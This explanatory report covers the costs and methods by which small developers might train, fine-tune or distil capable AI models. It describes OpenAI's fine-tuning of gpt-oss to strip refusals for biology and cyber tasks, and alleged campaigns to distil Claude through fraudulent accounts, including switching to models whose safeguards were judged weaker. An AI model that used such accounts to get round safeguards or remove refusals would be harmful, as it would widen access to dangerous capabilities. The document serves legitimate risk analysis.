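After training its two smaller models, the team began the main run, for Trinity Large, on 2,048 of Nvidia's new B300 chips. Trinity Large has 256 "experts" (sub-networks) in most of its layers, and for each token it uses four of them plus one that is always on. The run nearly failed because, in the first attempts, the network gradually stopped spreading work evenly among the experts, some experts collapsed, and the model stopped improving. Lucas Atkins, the chief technology officer, says this lasted about ten days.

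Smaller corrections only postponed the problem, so the team made six changes at once. Training then ran smoothly to the end, but Sirovatka and colleagues had no time to find out which changes had worked. A large laboratory could have tested them one by one. Arcee had staked most of its money on limited time on one cluster, and a small team with slightly worse luck could have had nothing to release. Such failures get little publicity, so Arcee's success probably makes this route look safer than it is.

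Accounts differ on whether Arcee's $20 million paid for Trinity Large alone. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* links the sum to the base model's 33-day training run. Arcee's statement, which Interconnects quotes, says the $20 million covered all four models and six months of work. The arithmetic supports Arcee's account, since running 2,048 chips for 33 days comes to about 1.6 million chip-hours, which would cost $3 million to $5 million at the $2 to $3 an hour assumed earlier. Even at $6 an hour, a generous allowance for newer chips, the run would have cost less than $10 million.

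### How far Trinity Large was behind

Arcee set out to match the base version of GLM 4.5, which Z.AI released in July 2025, and roughly did so with Trinity Large in January 2026. Trinity Large was therefore about six months behind a leading open-weight base model at release, though it used only about 40% as many active parameters.

The gap between finished models was wider. Arcee released a reasoning version, Trinity Large Thinking, on 1 April 2026, and Design for Online's *Arcee AI* gives its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as 31.9. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), published at the end of that month, gives the leading models' scores.

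| Model | Weights | Intelligence Index, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | closed | 57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | closed | 57 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 54 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | open | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 52 |
| Trinity Large Thinking | open | 32 |

Arcee's model was 28 points behind the best closed model and 22 behind the best open ones. It also fell short of the 42 points with which GLM-4.7 led the open-weight models when this version of the index launched, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Arcee's model did worse with a second independent tester, Vals AI, whose *Trinity Large Thinking* (2026) ranks it 61st of 67, with a score of 18%.

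Arcee's own results are better on some tests. The Decoder reports that the model scored 91.9 on PinchBench, a test of AI agents, against 93.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 76.3 against 89.2. Strong results on a few agent tests still matter because misuse often requires one particular skill rather than all-round ability.

The gap was partly due to how little post-training the model had received. Pre-training used up most of the cluster time, so Sirovatka and colleagues describe the January version as a preliminary release. That version scored 24 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, while the April version, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 96. A team that has finished pre-training can evidently improve its model a lot in a few months.

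Trinity Large is good evidence that about 30 people with $20 million and capable partners can train a 400-billion-parameter model, but it does little to show that such a team can reach the frontier. The technical report covers tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and speed, but none for dangerous capabilities, so readers can't tell from it how close the model came to having them.

### Training on scattered machines

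Arcee needed thousands of chips in one place, but if volunteers could train a model together over the internet, a community might not need to rent a large cluster.

The main obstacle is communication between groups of chips. Usually, each group trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the groups constantly combine their changes, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each copy train alone for much longer between exchanges. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that this can reduce communication by a factor of up to 500. INTELLECT-1, a model that Prime Intellect trained across several continents, combined its copies only once every 38 minutes.

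By mid-2025 Prime Intellect and another start-up, Nous Research, had each pre-trained models of around 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. The models scored worse than others of similar size, but their developers mainly wanted to show that the method worked. Start-ups working on this kind of training had raised about $145 million and hoped to train a model as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year.

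Volunteers could in principle supply a lot of compute. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on donated computers, passed 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak with about 280,000 graphics processors. If a similar pool managed a tenth of that speed on AI training, it would perform about 8 × 10²³ FLOP in three months, more than half of what was used to train Trinity Large. This estimate is probably optimistic, since Kryś and colleagues warn that training a model is very different from simulating proteins, and home computers have little memory and slow connections.

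Training a model on scattered computers therefore changes who could supply the compute more than it changes how much a good model needs. Large companies can use the same methods to link their data centres, so Kryś and colleagues expect them to keep their lead. Prime Intellect itself trained Trinity Large with Arcee on a conventional cluster.

### Other teams that train from scratch

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, released Olmo 3 in November 2025. The largest version has 32 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost as much compute as Trinity Large used. The institute published its data and code as well as the weights, so other teams can reuse its work. Arcee modelled part of its long-document training on Olmo 3's data mix and used one of the institute's datasets.

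A team with this kind of experience can make small versions cheaply. Lambert, who worked on the Olmo models, tells Arcee in the Interconnects interview that a one-billion-parameter version takes about eleven days to train on 128 H100 chips. At $2 to $3 a chip-hour, that costs $70,000 to $100,000.

Two results from 2026 suggest that the barriers are falling faster than Arcee's experience implies. Mirendil's lone researcher needed AI agents and just under $10 million of compute but didn't need an engineering team, so a shortage of skilled staff may soon do less to stop small developers from catching up with the leaders.

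Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in late April 2026, with about a fiftieth of the compute. If the efficiency of methods improves sixfold a year, it should have improved only about threefold between then and early December. DeepSeek may not have been using the most efficient methods available even in April, so some of Magic's saving could come from catching up with what closed laboratories already knew. The $0.5 million price covers the compute but not the research that produced the method.

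Other small developers' prospects depend largely on whether they can get methods like Magic's. A fiftyfold reduction in compute would cut a run of 10²⁵ FLOP to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which a team with 100 borrowed H100 chips could complete in under three months.

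## The view that the original release matters more than who modifies it

A small developer who wants a strong model rarely needs to train one from scratch. By the end of April 2026, anyone could download open-weight models far stronger than Arcee's Trinity Large Thinking. People who hold the third view conclude that the most capable models from small developers will usually be derivatives, and that most of the danger in a derivative was already public once the original weights were released. They therefore consider the original developer's pre-release tests the most important.

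Testing original models is also more practical than testing every modified version. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that by August 2025, developers had shared more than 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Testing one a day would take more than 900 years. The commentary opposes most restrictions on open models but accepts that governments could require frontier developers to get outside evaluations before a release.

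### Marginal risk

The usual way to judge what a release adds is to estimate its marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for doing this for deliberate misuse. For example, an open model that gives accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic adds little risk if a web search turns up the same information.

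Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst names a specific threat and the people who might carry it out, estimates the risk without open models, and assesses how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst then examines the evidence that open models increase the risk, estimates how easily new defences could offset the increase, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stress that the six studies aren't necessarily wrong, but are insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk.

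They also assessed the marginal risk in two cases themselves. They judged it low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They made that judgment in early 2024, when they knew of no attacker who had succeeded in using an open model this way, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026. For sexualised images of real people made without their consent, they found considerable marginal risk and plenty of documented harm.

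The method doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks and can't cover threats that nobody has thought of, and both limits matter for release decisions.

### What a derivative adds

The same reasoning applies to a derivative. For any harmful task, the gain in capability is:

gain = what people can do with the derivative − what they could already do with the best alternative

The alternatives to a derivative include the original model, other companies' models and other people's derivatives. Suppose the best available model scores 50 on a test of some harmful skill. A large firm then releases a model that scores 54, or 60 with further training, and a small developer later publishes a derivative that scores 62. The derivative scores 8 points more than the original did at release, but it adds only 2 points for an attacker skilled enough to have trained the original to 60. If someone else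 had already published a derivative that scored 61, the new one would add only 1. The original release raised the score available to the same attacker by 10 points, from 50 to 60.

However, an attacker who can download a model but can't train one gains the full 8 points, going from 54 to 62, if no other derivative exists. Tse and colleagues similarly point out that once someone shares a harmful version, many others can use it without repeating the work. They also note that few people can modify the largest open-weight models, because doing so takes substantial compute and expertise. Publishing a modified model makes more difference when fewer people could have made it themselves.

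For non-consensual images, at least, it matters a great deal who modifies a model and what they publish. Kapoor and colleagues explain that people can fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and that non-experts find a published fine-tuned version much easier to use than older tools such as Photoshop. They think it is too late to stop the original models from spreading, since many run on a phone or laptop, but they consider a crackdown on the tailored versions both feasible and justified. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

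Language models may not follow the same pattern. A fine-tuned image model produces harmful images directly, but someone using a language model to help make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. A derivative that makes the language model somewhat easier to use may therefore change the outcome much less.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

The third view depends on original developers being able to find out what others could make from their weights. OpenAI attempted this in its worst-case fine-tuning study of gpt-oss-120b. Earlier open releases had mostly come with figures on how often the model refused dangerous requests, but OpenAI considered these inadequate because they describe only the released version.

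OpenAI imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who couldn't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That was a large budget for modifying an existing model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the model took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost about $4 million to $6 million at $2 to $3 an hour. Even $1 million would pay for roughly a sixth to a quarter of that computing.

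OpenAI then trained versions of the model to stop refusing and to do as well as possible in either biology or cybersecurity, using the reinforcement learning methods behind its reasoning models. It left out AI self-improvement, the third area in which it tracks severe risks, because it thought that gpt-oss was far from dangerous there and that a little more training wouldn't make it dangerous.

For biology, the study compared the result with o3 and three leading open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For cybersecurity, it compared the result only with o3. The table combines results from the study and the model card.

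| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 1 point higher | about level with Kimi K2 | above 63%, the 80th-percentile expert |
| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | lower | slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | below 42%, the median expert |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | lower | about level with all three | above roughly 20% |
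| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | lower | above all three | below 36.4%, the 80th-percentile expert |
| Professional-level security puzzles | 3 points lower | – | – |
| Five simulated computer networks, without hints | both 0% | – | – |

The two documents differ on tacit knowledge. The model card ranks o3 first, and Zhang puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind OpenAI's closed model. The study used a version from shortly before release, which may explain the difference. A gap of about a point either way hardly matters.

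SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

Fine-tuning helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. On the long-form biology questions, gpt-oss as released scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline. OpenAI attributes most of the biology gains to removing refusals and to web browsing. Neither helped much in cybersecurity, where the original model hadn't refused. The other methods OpenAI tried in cybersecurity added at most four percentage points.

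OpenAI also examined keeping dangerous material out of pre-training, a precaution that only the original developer can take. It had roughly halved several kinds of biology data used for gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. Casper and colleagues cite other studies in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, so the method may work when developers apply it more thoroughly. If it does, the original developer has even more influence over what later modifiers can achieve.

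### How the results affected the release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach the company's "High" level in either area. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, because at least one existing open model scored about as well on most tests. The results contributed to its decision to publish the weights. In the paper's 2026 conference version, OpenAI calls the net new harm from the release "limited".

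OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful tasks but didn't do the same with the other open models in the comparison. It therefore underestimated what an attacker could get from those models and probably overestimated what gpt-oss added. This makes the finding of low marginal risk more convincing.

But the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss also fell during the tests, even though the model itself became no safer, because other developers released comparable models. When the tests began, the main open-weight model for comparison was DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found fine-tuned gpt-oss generally better. Alibaba then released Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, and OpenAI found both competitive with it.

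The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 warns that such comparisons can lead to a "boiling frog" problem, in which each release looks harmless beside the one before it while the total risk keeps rising. If ten developers in turn each release a model 2 points more capable than the best one available, capability rises by 20 points even though no single release adds much. The remedy is to decide in advance how much total risk is tolerable. OpenAI gives a similar warning and advises developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. The problem is worse for derivatives, which are far more numerous and usually differ from one another by small amounts.

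### Whether the test covers later derivatives

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that testing an original model does not cover its derivatives. A model that passes its tests can have derivatives that would fail them, and no mechanism ensures that anyone tests those derivatives before people use them. The gap between the model the developer tested and the models people run grows with each generation of derivatives.

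This is a strong objection to testing only the released version, since scores on the long-form questions jumped from about zero to above the expert baseline. It is a weaker objection to worst-case fine-tuning, in which the developer deliberately tests a modified version.

Whether test results still apply after a model is modified depends largely on whether the test measures behaviour or capability. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a standard safety document stating that its results apply to one release only and that anyone who modifies the model must evaluate it again. That is sensible for behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests, which Tse and colleagues say even well-intentioned fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken. But an upper limit on capability could still apply to modified versions. If OpenAI had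 found the most capability that anyone could ever get out of gpt-oss, no derivative could exceed it.

No experiment can establish such a limit. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that its cybersecurity results are probably lower bounds, because better tools or methods could raise them. The study's conclusion therefore applies to later derivatives only if OpenAI tried at least as hard as anyone else will, or if its result was so far below the dangerous level that later improvements won't reach it.

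OpenAI tried hard by the standards of August 2025, and few small developers could have matched its methods or budget. It is harder to judge how far the fine-tuned model fell below the "High" level. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods and urged OpenAI to publish clear criteria for that level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance but didn't disclose them. METR describes o3 as close to the "High" threshold in biology, and the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, so the safety margin in biology was probably small.

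In cybersecurity the margin looked much larger, since the model couldn't get through any of the simulated networks without hints. But OpenAI found that most failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time, using tools and persisting with a promising approach. Developers have since improved these skills quickly. Mozilla found that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, which suggests that such a margin can disappear fast.

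Better training methods also let later modifiers do more with the same money. If post-training improves at anything like the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for training as a whole, then a year after a model's release, a modifier could do with $1 million what would have cost $6 million at release. This doesn't show how much post-training has added to released models in practice, but a test result clearly becomes less reliable with age.

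Some modifiers also have data that the original developer lacks. OpenAI describes its training data as fairly small and incomplete in covering the relevant skills. A company that specialises in biology or security might have years of private records, and could make a model more dangerous without meaning to, because the same skills serve harmless and harmful purposes. METR gives almost the same example, of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss and releases the new weights for others to build on. That case falls outside the threat OpenAI had asked reviewers to consider. This start-up is the kind of small developer at issue here, and OpenAI's study offers little assurance about its model.

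The argument fails completely when the original developer didn't run such a test. Some large firms have released weights without publishing safety tests, and the technical report on Trinity Large contains no tests for dangerous capabilities. Someone who modifies such a model, even slightly, has no earlier result to rely on.

Later modifiers can also use stronger models as teachers. OpenAI produced some of its training material with o3 and a precursor to it. Anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is far more capable than either, and train gpt-oss on its answers. How much this would improve gpt-oss beyond the level OpenAI measured depends on how much of a teacher's ability a student model can acquire.

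## How much capability distillation carries over

A developer can teach an already capable model a specific skill, such as solving mathematics problems, for a few thousand dollars or less by training it on a stronger model's answers. Copying a broad range of abilities takes far more data and compute, and the companies accused of doing this with closed models all had large training operations of their own.

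### How training on a teacher's outputs works

The developer collects tasks that require the skill it wants the student model to learn, such as competition problems or programming requests. It gives them to the teacher model and saves the answers, ideally with the reasoning that led to them. If it can check the answers, it throws out the wrong ones. The student then trains on the rest much as it did in pre-training, by learning to predict each token of the teacher's answer. With enough examples, the student starts to solve new tasks the way the teacher does.

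A closed teacher model usually supplies only text. Someone who has the teacher's weights can also see the probability it assigned to every other possible token, which gives the student model more to learn from. Epoch considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on text alone, but most people in the field use the term for both.

Distillation takes less compute than reinforcement learning because the student doesn't have to find the solution itself. Suppose a model learning by trial and error solves a problem about once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt takes perhaps 5,000 tokens and receives a single score. If the model never succeeds, it learns almost nothing. A teacher can provide a correct solution of the same length, which gives the student 5,000 tokens to imitate.

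Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, estimate the cost by adding the teacher's work to the student's:

distillation compute ≈ (2 × teacher parameters × tokens) + (6 × student parameters × tokens)

The teacher's compute multiplier is 2 because the teacher only generates text and isn't trained. Distilling DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with open weights, into an 8-billion-parameter student takes an estimated 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times less than the 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP needed to pre-train a model of the student's size on 36 trillion tokens.

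Their inputs are rough. They count all 685 billion of the teacher's parameters, though only 37 billion are active, and they assume 600 million tokens of training data, while Epoch AI estimates about 4 billion. Using Epoch's figure and only the active parameters gives a total of about 4.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the two differences largely cancel out. At the chip prices assumed earlier, that costs $700 to $1,000. The actual cost would be somewhat higher because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does.

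The 2,000-fold saving leaves out the student's pre-training. The student in this example began as Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had pre-trained and released. A small developer can distil a model this cheaply only because a large developer has paid to pre-train the student.

### What DeepSeek-R1's students retained

DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama models of several sizes as students on R1's answers. Epoch compares the scores of four Qwen2.5 students with R1's on AIME, MATH (an easier set of mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond.

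| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter student came close to R1, but the smallest lost most of the harder skills. Much of this loss doesn't show up in MATH scores, because even the smallest student solved most of the problems. GPQA scores also overstate the small students' ability, because guessing among the four answers to each question scores 25%. The 32-billion student kept about 80% of R1's advantage over guessing, and the 1.5-billion student kept about 19%.

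The students still improved a great deal. Wani and colleagues compare Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a version distilled from R1. Distillation raised the model's score from 10 to 50.4 on AIME and from 30.4 to 49 on GPQA. The distilled version also beat Llama 3.3 70B, a model almost nine times its size that hadn't been distilled from R1.

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, but far fewer can be enough for a large gain. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 questions paired with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which costs about $14 to $21. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 56.7%, partly because of a simple method that makes it think for longer before it answers. That is still well below the 72.6% that DeepSeek's student model of the same size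 scored. All three main tests were in mathematics or science, so the result provides little evidence about other abilities.

Earlier evidence suggested that distillation carried over little capability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged most of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the models had hardly improved, except on tasks that the training examples covered well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style without its accuracy. The researchers concluded that developers would gain more from a better starting model than from more imitation.

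Teacher models now produce long chains of reasoning, so a student model can be trained on the method as well as the final answer. Starting models are also much stronger now, and s1 probably worked with so few examples because its student model had already learned most of the mathematics. The 2023 advice about better starting models therefore still seems right. The finding that student models improve mainly at what the examples cover also still seems right, but it is less reassuring when someone wants only one harmful skill.

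### Savings across a broad range of skills

Epoch tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves a developer who wants a generally capable model. Models distilled from R1 needed several times less pre-training compute than models trained without a teacher when judged by GPQA, and at least hundreds of times less when judged by MATH. Epoch takes this wide gap as a sign that single benchmarks are a poor guide.

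Its broader evidence comes from two other cases. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size while using a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require recalling facts.

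From this, Epoch guesses that distillation gives a several-fold saving across a broad range of skills, and it expects a much larger saving for a narrow skill. It calls the evidence patchy, and the two cases measure different things, tokens in one and parameters in the other. Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match its breadth of ability.

A several-fold saving helps a company already close to the frontier more than it helps a small one. If distillation cut the compute for a 10²⁶ FLOP run to a fifth, the run would still cost $28 million to $42 million at the prices used earlier.

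A better teacher also doesn't guarantee a gain. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast with Florian Brand of Prime Intellect, Lambert says that researchers who revisit the question keep finding that the strongest model isn't the best teacher. One of the best public collections of reasoning examples came from QwQ-32B, a model that was already old by then. Many people have tried and failed to improve on it with answers from much stronger models such as GLM-5.2. Lambert isn't sure that even unlimited access to Claude's reasoning would make one of the Olmo models smarter. He suspects that a student model may need to go back to an earlier stage of training to benefit, which would make distillation more expensive.

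### The companies accused of distilling Claude

Most public information about the largest known distillation attempts comes from the companies whose models were targeted. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It said it had traced each campaign to a company with high confidence, using technical records and in some cases evidence from other firms. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

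MiniMax accounted for most of the exchanges and mainly sought Claude's abilities in programming and using software tools. Anthropic says it detected this campaign while MiniMax was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The table compares the two accounts. The periods differ, so the September figures can't be used to rank the companies by overall use of Claude.

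| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Z.AI | – | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

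Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusations and uses them to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. The American government has since backed the general claim. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the allegations, and none of the companies responded to requests for comment.

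Even if every allegation is true, the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the student models improved. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert thought this amount of data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Anthropic says its own research produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figures.

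These cases are weak evidence about small developers. Alibaba is one of China's largest technology companies, and the others had chips, research teams and strong models before they trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale requires access to advanced chips.

A small developer could still copy a narrower skill. If a closed model's developer charged $10 to $25 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost $40,000 to $100,000, and a collection the size of s1's would cost very little. The 100 billion tokens attributed to MiniMax would cost $1 million to $2.5 million. Some developers don't need to query the teacher because they can buy other people's conversations with it. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from data vendors who had collected them through intermediary services. Small developers could buy transcripts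 too, but they would have less control over which skills the examples cover.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

The most prominent accusation concerned Moonshot's Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model of the summer. On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot announced K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had information that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026) reports that he also accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for distilling American models while avoiding detection.

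Several researchers objected that there was no evidence for the claim (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The Chinese embassy in Washington called it "entirely unfounded". Moonshot had made no official comment when SiliconANGLE published its article, but one of its employees, Randy Xia, pointed out that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness world record (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

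Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, also said that nobody could distil that much data, train a model and release it within two weeks of Fable becoming public.

The timing rules out Fable's answers as the foundation of K3, unless Moonshot had access to Fable before July, but Moonshot could still have added them late in K3's development. If K3 has about 104 billion active parameters, like K3.1 Pro, training it on 4 billion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 1,000 chips could do in under two hours. Collecting and checking the data would take longer, and developers usually do this kind of training before reinforcement learning, so a late addition would have been awkward but possible.

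Lambert doubts that distillation could have contributed much, whichever model was the teacher. In the essay on K3 for Interconnects, he wrote that any contribution was "at most to a relatively small degree". He argues that if distillation could explain such a strong model, other developers could easily catch up with K3 or GLM by training on those models' answers, and they haven't caught up. This is a good argument that distillation isn't sufficient, but it doesn't show that distillation contributed little, because the other developers may have had worse starting models or done less reinforcement learning.

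Anthropic's September account supports part of the accusation but not the claim about Fable. Anthropic says Moonshot collected Claude's reasoning to train its own models, mostly from Opus, an older and less capable line than Fable. It found only one distillation case that involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.AI. Lambert also thinks Chinese developers use Opus for some of their training examples. Moonshot may well have trained K3 partly on Claude's answers, but nobody has published evidence that it used Fable or measured how much such training helped.

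### What a student can't easily copy

Lambert and Brand think distillation matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Imitation helps a student model get started on a new kind of task and shapes its style, which is why some models introduce themselves as Claude. In their view, the strongest abilities come later, when the model trains on a very large number of difficult tasks and learns from its own results. Epoch also expects that companies with less compute will have to build training environments and do this training themselves.

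The technology writer Ben Thompson has argued the opposite, that reinforcement learning makes distillation more useful because a strong model can grade the student's attempts. Lambert replies that this would be slow and very expensive, and might work no better than a grader built for the purpose. Thinking Machines' Inkling, for example, made more than 30 million attempts during reinforcement learning, according to Raschka. If each were 20,000 tokens long and the grader cost $5 per million tokens, grading them all would cost about $3 million.

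Moonshot could afford that, but many small developers couldn't. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and Z.AI of using Claude as a grader, so Thompson's account has some truth to it. But when Anthropic first reported DeepSeek doing this, the whole campaign involved only about 150,000 exchanges across all uses, far too few to grade a training run like Inkling's.

A closed model's developer can also withhold the outputs that a student model would need. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and its safety filters block many requests about hacking and biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't offer its Mythos models to the general public, and says it hasn't seen anyone try to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview.

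These restrictions work only if other developers' models are also hard to copy. Anthropic says Z.AI tried to distil Fable's cyber skills before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because Fable's safeguards made the answers less useful. Z.AI's staff then switched to another American company's leading model and Claude Opus 4.6, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. They used Opus 4.6 mostly to grade the other model's answers.

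Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but was much worse than leading American models at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this is because Anthropic blocks requests about advanced attacks, so if Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, few of them would have dealt with such attacks. The British and American government institutes that tested K3 didn't draw this conclusion.

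Blocked answers could explain K3's weakness on the exploit test, but so could too little reinforcement learning on long, difficult tasks. The lack of training could also explain why K3.1 Pro scored far below Fable 5.2 on Amazon's long programming tasks. Blocked answers can't explain that gap, because Anthropic sells Claude for ordinary programming. GLM-5.2 did even worse than K3 on the exploit test, which fits either explanation.

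Anthropic also reports that, in its own experiments, a student distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when its training examples contained little about those subjects. Anthropic's explanation is that the student picks up general reasoning, which it can apply to other subjects. This makes withholding look less effective, but the company gives no scores, so it's hard to say how large the effect is or how much the student already knew. If the effect is large, blocking dangerous questions will stop a student from copying the teacher's specialised knowledge but not from becoming more dangerous.

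In an April 2026 memo covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, because American companies will get better at detecting and stopping distillation. This might slow the next generation of distilled models, but it would not affect open-weight models that already have the abilities.

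### Learning from open-weight teachers

A developer that uses an open-weight teacher avoids most of these obstacles. It can run the teacher on its own or rented machines, where no provider can close its account, hide the reasoning or filter the answers. Some licences restrict how people may use a model's outputs, but the teacher's developer can't see whether anyone is breaking them.

Generating 4 billion tokens with Kimi K3.1 Pro is also cheap. It takes about 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would cost $1,200 to $1,700 at the earlier prices. Even if generating text is ten times less efficient than training, the cost is less than $20,000. A small team would have more trouble running such a large model at all.

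Thinking Machines, a well-funded start-up, used such teachers in training Inkling. It describes Inkling as a model trained from scratch, with 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens of pre-training data. Pre-training therefore took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the 6ND rule. Post-training began with examples written by open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and most of the remaining post-training compute went into reinforcement learning, according to Raschka. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) also reports the use of Kimi's data.

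Inkling ended up about as capable as its teacher, Kimi K2.5, and better at some things. In Thinking Machines' comparison, Inkling scored 87.2% on GPQA Diamond and Kimi K2.5 scored 87.9%, while on Terminal Bench, a test of programming agents, Inkling scored 63.8% and Kimi K2.5 scored 51.3%. A student model can therefore outperform its teacher. But most of Inkling's ability probably came from its own pre-training and reinforcement learning, so a small developer who copied only the distillation step shouldn't expect the same result.

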